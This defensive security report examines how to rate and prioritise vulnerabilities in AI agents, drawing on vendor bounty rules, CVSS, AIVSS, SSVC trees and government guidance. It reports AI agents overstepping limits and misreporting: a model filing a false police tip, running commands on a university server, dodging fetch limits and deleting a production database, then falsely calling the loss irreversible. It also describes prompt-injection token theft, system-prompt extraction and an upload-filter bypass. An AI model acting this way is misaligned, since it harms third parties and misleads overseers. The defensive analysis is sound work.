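Microsoft and Google publish rules for their own products that help explain both positions. Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs some, such as a click. Running commands on a victim's computer would fit one of these descriptions. Microsoft has separate severity rules for Windows, which rate a flaw by the most serious class of harm an attacker can cause by combining it with something the product does by design.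 By that reasoning, an extension's full access to the computer would not lower the rating just because Anthropic intended it.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also support leaving the product as it is. Google distinguishes a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features". Google would usually keep such a feature and add protections against its misuse. Many extensions are useful because they can act on the user's computer, so removing that ability would defeat the product's purpose.

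This argument explains why a simple patch may not exist, but it doesn't reduce the harm. A user who installs an extension has agreed to let Claude run commands, not to let a stranger do so through a calendar invitation. Google's category also calls for protections. The stronger defence of Anthropic's position is that customers can avoid the danger by not connecting a powerful extension to a calendar that outsiders can write to. That defence supports scoring deployments differently, and it holds only if customers know the combination is dangerous.

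### What vendors leave unscored

Vendors also decide which reports count as vulnerabilities. TecnetOne describes two findings about Copilot by a researcher named Russell, who reported extracting its system prompt and bypassing its upload filter by encoding a restricted file as plain text. TecnetOne notes that some researchers consider the exposure of a system prompt critical, while others consider it inevitable. Under Microsoft's AI severity rules, extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Nine of the 13 data theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web sought system prompts, whose loss has no severity under those rules.

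The severity of bypassing the upload filter depends partly on whose harm counts. A 2024 version of Microsoft's bounty terms lists prompt injection that affects only the attacker among the reports that typically earn no reward. An organisation that relied on the filter to keep certain files out of Copilot could reasonably argue that a bypass harms it, even if the user seems to affect only their own session.

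A report can also fall outside a reward programme for reasons unrelated to severity. Google's criteria for AI reports exclude problems it already knows about and harmful uses that other tools already make possible (Google, 2023). Microsoft's terms exclude types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. A serious, well-known injection problem could fall under any of these exclusions. "Out of scope" may therefore mean only that the vendor won't pay for the report.

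Microsoft also doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and only decides whether to investigate it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

Vendors sometimes accept a vulnerability report without publishing a severity score. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers prompt injection attacks that the researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated against three coding tools. The tools read pull requests and other data on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and an attacker could plant text there to steal access tokens and other secrets. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier, so users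 of older versions had no warning.

The small payments don't prove that the vendors considered the flaws minor, because bounty rules often give more weight to the product than to the victim's loss. SecurityWeek reports that Google offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, but only up to $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product, even though the victim could lose just as much.

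The lack of a public record matters more than the size of the payment. EchoLeak received a CVE identifier and a score even though customers didn't need to take any action. Users of the three coding tools may have needed to update, but they had no score or notice to act on.

### A false tip to the police

Some harmful events involve no attacker and no obvious flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

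In the best-known case, an automated test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through the form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

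Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October, according to a note in Anthropic's report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

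Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred and the police were describing how long the company took to notice and report it. CVSS has no metric for that delay, although the delay can affect the harm. For example, an agent that sent one false tip a day would have sent 72 before anyone stopped it.

The outcome also depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Suppose one in ten such tips gets through, and each of those takes investigators 20 hours. The average tip would then take two hours of their time, although nine in ten would take none. One harmless outcome is therefore weak evidence about the average. Nobody has published how many forms the model submitted during the test.

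CVSS can describe some of the events in Anthropic's report, but only by scoring a weakness in someone's software:

| What Claude did | Weakness that CVSS could score |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server | An injection flaw in the university's script |
| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | An access token exposed in the agency's public dashboard |
| Used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool | Possibly a gap in the tool's limits |
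| Sent a false tip to the police | None in the website, which accepted a message as intended |

In the first two rows, the score would measure how dangerous the weakness is, whoever exploits it, but would not reflect that an agent exploited it unprompted while doing ordinary work. The severity rating would also attach to the university and the state agency, although Anthropic's model caused the events.

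An analyst who found that the false tip caused no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would give it a CVSS score of 0. Under AIVSS, if the agent had a factor sum of 6.0, the tip would still score 5.8, or Medium, with the default multipliers. But all of that score would come from the agent's characteristics, so the same agent would also get 5.8 for signing up to a newsletter. Neither score reflects what the police objected to, which was an invented account presented as if a person with knowledge of a killing had written it.

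Anthropic also applied another standard, calling these behaviours significantly less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the incidents it had reported in July and September. That standard includes how worrying the behaviour is as a sign of what the model might do later. In its September assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. By contrast, Anthropic thought that Haiku was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Whether Haiku meant to mislead anyone matters for predicting its behaviour, but it doesn't change how much time a detective would have lost by following up the false tip.

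Anthropic also assessed the severity of its own models' actions. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. The public cannot see the number of affected sites or the logs, but an outside assessor could check both.

### How much of the Binance theft to attribute to an AI tool

The previous cases caused little or no loss, but in late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert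 says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

A company's internal tool doesn't normally get a CVE identifier or a public score, so anyone who wants to rate the flaw has to decide how much of the loss to attribute to it. Suppose the theft took six steps, all of them necessary, and the attackers would have had a 70% chance of finding another route if the AI tool had resisted. Different rules then give very different figures:

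| Rule for attributing the loss | Loss attributed to the tool |
|---|---|
| The whole loss, because the theft needed this step | $6.3 billion |
| The expected loss that a secure tool would have prevented | $1.89 billion |
| An equal share for each of the six steps | $1.05 billion |
| Nothing, if another route was certain to work | $0 |

If a company applies the first rule to every step, the six steps together account for $37.8 billion, six times what the hackers stole. An equal split adds up to the right total, but it doesn't show what fixing any one step would achieve. The expected loss prevented is the most useful figure for deciding whether to secure the tool, but it is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the attackers would have done instead.

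Even if the figure for this theft is correct, a typical hijacking would be less severe, because most attackers who hijack an internal AI tool will not have spent months preparing the other steps. If one hijacking in 1,000 led to a theft of this size and the rest cost nothing, the average loss would be $6.3 million. A company that entered $6.3 billion as its loss per successful hijacking would overestimate its risk a thousandfold.

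CVSS avoids the attribution problem by rating what an attacker could do through the flaw, regardless of the eventual loss. The score would depend on whether the tool could only read internal documents or could also approve transfers. But an attacker may use a read-only tool to learn whom to deceive next, and the score would largely not reflect that contribution. The LiteLLM compromise involved a similar chain, which began in the build setup of a different product.

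### Why the same disputes recur

A single flaw in the email assistant could cause all of these disagreements. Suppose a researcher shows that a planted message makes the assistant forward a contract to a stranger. The vendor replies that the attack fails when employees approve outgoing mail, and that the customer in this case had turned approval off. Both are right about the configuration they tested, so the flaw needs a separate score for each configuration.

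A researcher and a vendor could still disagree about the size of the loss. Suppose one mailbox in a hundred holds merger plans whose theft would cost the victim $5 million, and a theft from any other mailbox would cost $2,000. The typical loss is $2,000, the average is about $52,000 and the worst case is $5 million. A researcher who follows CVSS will describe something near the worst case, while a vendor may think of the typical customer and an insurer would want the average.

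The contract may also contain a supplier's prices. If the theft costs the company $50,000 and the supplier $200,000, the company's accounts include only a fifth of the harm. The Philadelphia police and the families in unsolved cases were third parties like the supplier, because they had no part in Anthropic's test.

Responsibility for fixing a flaw should not affect its severity score, because the victim's loss is the same whoever was supposed to prevent it. In practice, responsibility often affects whether the flaw is scored at all. A vendor that blames the flaw on customer settings has little reason to request a CVE identifier, and the customer, who could change those settings, may never learn that they are dangerous.

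## How security teams can set priorities without reliable scores

A security team has to decide what to fix this week even if nobody knows how often attackers will try or succeed. It can often base that decision on facts that are easier to establish, such as whether attackers already use a flaw and what the agent could damage.

### A decision tree in place of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with the agency in 2019, and the two developed a version for CISA's own use in 2020. In that version, which CISA (2022) sets out in a guide, the analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

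1. **Exploitation.** Is there credible evidence that attackers use the flaw ("active"), only a public demonstration ("public PoC", for proof of concept), or neither ("none")? A well-known method of attack also counts as a public PoC.
2. **Automation.** Can an attacker reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw? One effective barrier is enough for a "no".
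3. **Technical impact.** Does the attacker gain total control of the software or see everything on the system ("total"), or less than that ("partial")?
4. **Mission and well-being.** How much do essential functions depend on the product, and how badly could a compromise hurt people? A small table combines the two answers into low, medium or high.

Each of the 36 possible combinations leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" brings in supervisors and calls for a fix sooner than usual. "Act" brings in the organisation's leadership and calls for a fix as soon as possible.

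For the email assistant, the attack method is well known, so exploitation is "public PoC" unless someone has evidence of an attack on this product. An attacker can send the same message to thousands of addresses, and employees will ask for summaries anyway, so the attack can probably be automated. The assistant can read and forward the whole mailbox, which makes the technical impact total. If it supports essential work without being essential itself, and a theft would not endanger the public, the last answer is medium and the outcome is Track*.

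An analyst could reasonably dispute several of those answers, but not every dispute matters:

| Answer that changes | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Track* |
| Attackers cannot automate the attack | Track* |
| Technical impact is partial | Track |
| Mission and well-being is high | Attend |
| Exploitation is active | Act |
| Exploitation is active, but attackers cannot automate it | Attend |

The team can put off debating automation, because either answer leads to the same action. Evidence of a real attack moves the flaw from Track* to Act. In AIVSS, the same evidence raises the goal manipulation example's score by less than 0.2 points.

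This sensitivity to evidence is also the tree's main weakness for agents. All four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation, but a theft through an email assistant may leave no recognisable evidence, so the flaw could stay at Track* while attackers use it. The tree also has no "unknown" answer. CISA instead makes the most reasonable assumption from past events, which it acknowledges requires reliable historical evidence. For agents, an analyst should at least note whether anyone looked for attacks before recording "no known attacks". The guide also advises dating the exploitation answer, because it changes often.

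The tree uses the attack success rate only to judge technical impact. Impact counts as partial if the attacker has a low chance of total control and cannot reasonably make enough attempts to overcome those odds. A success rate of 0.5% wouldn't make the impact partial on its own, because the attacker can easily send another 200 emails. It might if the company blocked each sender after a few failures.

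CISA designed its tree for government and critical infrastructure, and the tree's mission question covers the effect on several organisations at once. CISA directs organisations with other needs to alternative SSVC trees, so a private company would have to adapt the question to its own business.

### The draft tree for AI agents

CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, has a draft SSVC companion to AIVSS, titled *AIVSS*. Its decision table is complete, but its introduction is still a placeholder. The security vendor Spektion reports that OWASP also offers a calculator that combines AIVSS with SSVC outcomes.

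The draft keeps the exploitation question and replaces the rest with two new ones, on agentic impact and systemic impact. The agentic impact level is "copilot" for a closely supervised assistant that cannot execute code, "specialist" for an agent with significant autonomy in one field, and "prime mover" for one with broad autonomy that can direct other systems. Systemic impact is contained, significant or critical. The outcomes are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. In CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, "defer" means not acting at present, and "immediate" means using all possible resources and perhaps pausing normal operations.

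An injection flaw in the email assistant would again count as a public PoC. If a theft would have a significant impact, the outcome is out-of-cycle for a specialist and scheduled for a copilot, but it is hard to decide which of these the assistant is. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends deriving the level from three smaller ratings: the agent's power to act, its connection to its environment, and how predictable it is. Suppose the company makes the employee approve every outgoing message. The assistant now fits the written description of a copilot. But if its three ratings are "constrained", "connected" and "uncertain", the table still classes it as a specialist. It becomes a copilot only if its behaviour is also fully verifiable. The deadline for fixing the flaw therefore depends on whether the team uses the written description or the table.

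The AIVSS document leaves open whether analysts should rate the agentic impact level for every flaw or once for the whole system. In the draft, CERT/CC wants them to rate it once for the whole system.

It may also recreate the crowding at the top of the AIVSS scale, because 19 of its 27 combinations lead to out-of-cycle or immediate action. In CISA's tree, 14 of the 36 combinations lead to Attend or Act. Some combinations will be much more common than others, so these counts don't predict how many real flaws will fall in each group. However, the only route to "defer" requires that no public method of attack exists, so ordinary prompt injection can't be deferred.

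### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Both trees start from evidence of exploitation, which is scarce for prompt injection. A team can instead assume that an attack will eventually work, and rank its agents by the consequences.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports this approach. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Developers can prevent SQL injection by separating the database command from user-supplied data. Language models lack that separation, so a complete fix may never arrive, the agency explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

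On this view, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. IT Brief UK reports that the agency wants teams to assume hostile prompts will arrive, and to limit which systems the AI component can reach and what it can trigger. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC official says that if the remaining risk is too high, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

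To rank agents this way, a team lists what each one can read, change, send and spend, including through other agents that trust it. It then describes the worst realistic use of those abilities and works out whether anyone could reverse it. The agents below are invented examples:

| Agent | Worst realistic use of its tools | Whether the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only bot that answers staff questions from a public handbook | False answers | Yes, by correcting them |
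| Calendar assistant | Cancelled or moved meetings | Mostly, if it keeps a record of changes |
| Email assistant | Confidential documents sent to strangers | No |
| Production code agent | Sabotaged software and deleted customer data | Partly, if the agent cannot reach the backups |

Whether the company can undo an action often matters more than how dramatic the action sounds. If an agent deletes 10,000 records and last night's backup works, the company loses a day of changes. If the email assistant sends one contract to a competitor, the company can't undo the disclosure. But a backup only helps if the agent can't reach it. OWASP describes an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, using only valid commands that its permissions allow. The root directory contains everything else on the machine, including any backups stored there.

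Reversibility shouldn't decide the ranking alone, because some irreversible harm is small. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Losing a spot on a waiting list is much less harmful than a data breach that takes a month to repair. But the harm fell on someone who had never agreed to the assistant's involvement, and the user would probably have missed it when estimating their own losses.

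### Permissions to keep apart

Some rules need even less judgement because they depend only on an agent's permissions. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal data.

The email assistant has all three. A stranger's message supplies the instructions, the mailbox supplies the secrets, and outgoing mail delivers them. Taking away any one of these prevents that theft:

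- If the assistant reads only messages from colleagues, strangers cannot instruct it directly, but it can no longer summarise customers' mail.
- If it cannot open confidential folders, an attacker can steal only what remains.
- If it can write only to colleagues, it cannot email documents to an outsider.

Restricting the recipients is probably the least inconvenient option, but it works only if the assistant has no other way to send data out. For example, an assistant that can open web addresses could leak stolen text by including it in an address on the attacker's server.

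In 2025 Meta published a related rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". As Help Net Security describes it, an agent that runs without human approval may have at most two of Willison's three properties, and an agent with all three needs human supervision. Under this rule, the email assistant could keep all its abilities if the employee approved what it sent.

Two colleagues who apply either rule to the same agent's settings should get the same result, and a new model version doesn't change it. But the rules don't distinguish between agents that have all three properties. An assistant that can access one trainee's mailbox fails just as one that can access every mailbox in the company does. Willison's test is also about data theft, so an agent that reads web pages and manages files but can't send anything out would pass, even though a planted page could make it delete the files.

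The protection from Meta's exception depends on how well people check what they approve. If an employee approves 50 messages a day out of habit, the company complies with the rule but gains little protection. The employee is more likely to notice a theft if the approval prompt shows the recipient and attachments and appears only for outside addresses.

Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, objects that people underestimate how severely a rule against the combination restricts useful agents. Customer service, for instance, involves reading strangers' messages, looking up private records and replying. A company may therefore do better to use the rule to decide which agents need closer review than to ban every agent that fails it.

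### Government guidance from 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice rules out an email assistant that can read merger plans.

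One of their scenarios shows why they emphasise permissions so heavily. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An analyst who scored only the flaw in the tool could easily rate it minor.

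For organisations that go ahead, the agencies recommend rating each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is more useful than one rating for the whole agent. For example, the email assistant could summarise and draft messages without approval, but need approval to send a file outside the company. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

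The guidance suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. A second agent adds less protection if it reads the same planted text, since the attacker may fool both. The agencies also advise a phased rollout, with the organisation extending an agent's access as evaluations support it and withdrawing access after failures.

The agencies ask for likelihood ratings but acknowledge that the evidence behind them is weak. They say that threat intelligence on agents is still developing, and that existing evaluations only partly reflect real deployments and can give different results after small changes in wording. Until the evidence improves, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

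### A ranking with ranges

Ranking agents by consequence alone ignores how often attackers try. A team can account for this without knowing the number of attempts, because it only has to compare agents with each other. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a successful attack through the email assistant would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, and one through a read-only bot between $100 and $1,000. The company doesn't know how many attempts either will face or how many will succeed, but it expects both numbers to be the same for the two agents. Dividing one risk by the other removes them:

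assistant's risk ÷ bot's risk = assistant's loss ÷ bot's loss

The smallest ratio is $20,000 ÷ $1,000, or 20, and the largest is $200,000 ÷ $100, or 2,000. The assistant ranks higher for every combination of losses, whether attackers try ten times a year or ten thousand. It would still rank higher if the bot faced ten times as many attempts as the assistant.

The comparison with a production code agent is harder. A successful attack there would cost between $1 million and $10 million, which is 5 to 500 times the loss through the assistant. Strangers can email the assistant directly, so it probably faces more attempts. With the same success rate for both, the order depends on how many more:

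| Attempts on the assistant for each attempt on the code agent | Which agent has the higher risk |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | The code agent, for every loss in the ranges |
| 5 to 500 | Either, depending on the losses |
| More than 500 | The assistant, for every loss in the ranges |

The company should start by counting attempts on each agent. A more precise success rate for the model the agents share would not help rank them, because it would change both risks by the same factor. If last year's logs show 200 malicious messages to the assistant and 100 planted instructions in material that the code agent read, the ratio is 2 and the code agent ranks first. The ranking holds even if the logs missed most attempts, provided they missed a similar share for both agents.

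If the logs instead contain 200 attempts against the assistant and 8 against the code agent, the ratio is 25, which is not enough to rank the two threats. Because 8 is a small count, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 59. More counting would narrow that range but probably leave it between 5 and 500, so the company should now examine the losses. Suppose a review of the mailbox and the production system narrows the loss estimates to $30,000 to $40,000 for the assistant and $3 million to $4 million for the code agent. The code agent's loss is then at least 75 times as large, which is more than the plausible maximum of 59 for the attempt ratio, so the code agent ranks first.

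The success rates cancel only if they are the same. Attack success rates can differ greatly between two agents that run on the same model, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment and on a computer screen showed. If attacks on the assistant succeed four times as often, the boundaries in the table fall from 5 and 500 to 1.25 and 125. Testing both agents against equally determined attackers could measure that difference.

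The calculation also compares average losses. But a company that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss may sensibly put the code agent first, even if the assistant has the higher average loss.

Sometimes a team should work on a lower-risk agent first. Suppose the code agent's expected loss is $500,000 a year, and isolating it would take six months and halve the loss. The assistant's expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an administrator could cut it by 80% this afternoon by blocking outside recipients. The team should make the quick change first and then start the long project.

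### Putting the priorities into practice

Flaws that attackers already exploit should come first, because the team doesn't have to guess whether anyone will try. CISA's June 2026 directive sets deadlines for US federal agencies on this principle, and CISA (2026) recommends the approach to other organisations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reduces the directive to four questions: whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how severe the technical impact is. Every KEV flaw has a deadline of 14 days or less. A flaw outside the catalogue can wait until the next major upgrade if the system is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

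The table applies the tree to the email assistant and to a Langflow server with a KEV flaw that gives attackers full control. In all four rows, attackers can automate the exploit and the impact is total.

| Flaw | In KEV | Publicly exposed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow server open to the internet | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for compromise |
| Langflow server on an internal network | Yes | No | 3 days, plus a check for compromise |
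| Email assistant, if strangers' mail counts as exposure | No | Yes | 3 days |
| Email assistant, if it does not | No | No | 60 days |

The last two rows are only an illustration, because the directive concerns security updates, which rarely exist for prompt injection. They show that an unclear definition can matter as much as missing data. The tree counts a system as exposed if untrusted parties can access it over a public network, but its developers may not have considered an assistant that strangers can reach only by email.

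FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, addresses two of these difficulties. It requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise, so providers treat unknown cases cautiously. It also lets providers mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer exploit it automatically or reach it over the internet, instead of fixing it completely. A company with an assistant it can't patch could adopt the same policy.

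#### Recording the evidence

A team that writes its evidence and confidence beside each estimate can see which number to improve. An invented record for the email assistant might look like this:

| Estimate | Value | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages per year | 100 to 400 | Three months of filter logs | Medium |
| Success rate per message | 0.1% to 4% | Attack test in May, on the previous model | Low |
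| Loss per theft | $20,000 to $200,000 | Review of the mailbox's contents | Medium |
| Known attacks on this product | None found | Vendor notices and KEV, checked on 1 December | Low, because the logs do not link actions to messages |

The success rate is the weakest estimate here. Its range spans a factor of 40, and it comes from testing a model the company no longer uses. A new attack test would therefore improve the estimate of the assistant's absolute risk more than another month of filter logs would.

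#### Checking that the order holds

Before acting on a ranking, the team should move each uncertain estimate to both ends of its range and see whether the order changes. It should also move several estimates at once, because the worst plausible values can occur together. In the example with ranges, the assistant always ranks above the read-only bot, so the team can act on that part of the order. It should treat the assistant and the code agent as tied until it has counted the attempts. If an overconfident analyst sets the ranges too narrow, the order will look more stable than it is.

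#### When to score again

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it. CERT/CC recommends reassessing an agent's impact level periodically, such as at major updates or changes in its architecture. Smaller changes can matter too, but usually only part of the assessment needs repeating:

| What changed | What to reassess |
|---|---|
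| A new model, or a major change to its instructions | Success rate |
| A new tool, permission or data source | Worst outcome, whether anyone can undo it, and the three-permission test |
| A new way for outsiders to reach the agent, such as shared calendars | Number of attempts and success rate |
| An approval step removed or made optional | Success rate and every rating that relied on the approval |
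| A report of a real attack on the product | Exploitation status, on the same day |

Product updates alone come too often for each one to trigger a full review. Of the agent projects OWASP tracked, seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, according to Help Net Security. A team could instead set up automatic alerts for changes to an agent's model, tools or permissions, and automatically run a small set of attack tests after each update.

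### Objections

Consequence-first ranking can end with everything rated critical. If analysts assume that every model will be fooled and every attacker will do the worst possible damage, any agent with access to a mailbox may end up in the top group. AIVSS has the same problem, since most of its worked examples are Critical. Loss ranges help because they separate a $200,000 loss from a $10 million loss even when both would be labeled "critical". A team can also insist on a strict order, since it can start only one job at a time. A high consequence also shows the team what to change, unlike a high score caused by a model's unpredictability. If the company removes the email assistant's access to the merger plans, the worst outcome becomes milder and the assistant moves down the list.

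Ranking agents by the damage they could do can still put the wrong one first. A code agent that reads only files written by its own small team could do enormous damage, but outsiders would find it hard to send it instructions. Security teams should therefore check whether untrusted text can reach an agent before assuming that someone will exploit it.

The permission rules also don't cover ordinary software bugs. An agent could satisfy the Rule of Two but run on an exposed Langflow server that an attacker can take over without using the model. Companies still need to patch the software around their agents, which is another reason to start with known exploited flaws.

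The rules can also miss mistakes and insider misuse. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, and no outside text or communication is involved. The guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for harm caused by interactions between parts of a system as well as by a flaw in one part. It takes more work than a three-item checklist, so a company might reserve it for agents that could do the most damage.

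Ranking threats by consequence first covers mistakes better, because an agent's permissions limit the damage whether or not there is an attacker. In the 2025 Replit case, a coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then invented thousands of records. Help Net Security notes that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection. The assistant also falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. A company should test its backups to find out whether it can restore its data, rather than ask the agent.

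Categories with deadlines can satisfy some managers and auditors who may object that they need numbers, since none of the four questions in CISA's directive requires a numerical score. FedRAMP reports that agencies must begin following the directive's deadlines by 7 December 2026, so auditors of US government systems will have to work with such categories. Where a contract or policy requires a score, the company can report its AIVSS or CVSS result and use its own ranking to assign work. For compliance, OWASP publishes a document that links AIVSS to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company can also give auditors a numerical range, such as "$20,000 to $200,000 per theft", which shows them more about what the company knows than a score of 8.3 does.

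### Evidence that these methods reduce harm

No published study appears to compare losses from agents at companies that use these methods with losses at companies that don't. CISA, which helped develop SSVC, reports that the method has allowed it to prioritise better, but gives no figures. The government guidance on agents includes no measurements of how much its controls reduce incidents.

The rule to fix exploited flaws first has the best indirect support. Attackers have at least tried to use every flaw in the KEV catalogue, which isn't known to be true of most CVEs. An hour spent fixing one of those flaws is therefore more likely to stop an attack than an hour spent on a random flaw. This is a reason to expect less harm, but the size of the reduction is unknown, and the argument is of little help with prompt injection.

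A security team can justify restricting an assistant's permissions by looking at how an attack works, without estimating how likely it is. If the assistant has no way to send data outside the company, an attacker cannot use it to do so, however easily the model is fooled. This holds only if nobody has overlooked a route out, which the company can check by having testers look for one.

Human approval has weaker support because it depends on what busy people notice. Measuring its effect on real thefts would take more assistants than most companies have. If 2% of email assistants suffered a theft each year and approval halved that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 assistants with approval and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A company can test the approval step itself much sooner. Testers can send 100 harmless injections that ask the assistant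 to email a dummy file outside the company, then count how many of the resulting messages employees approve.
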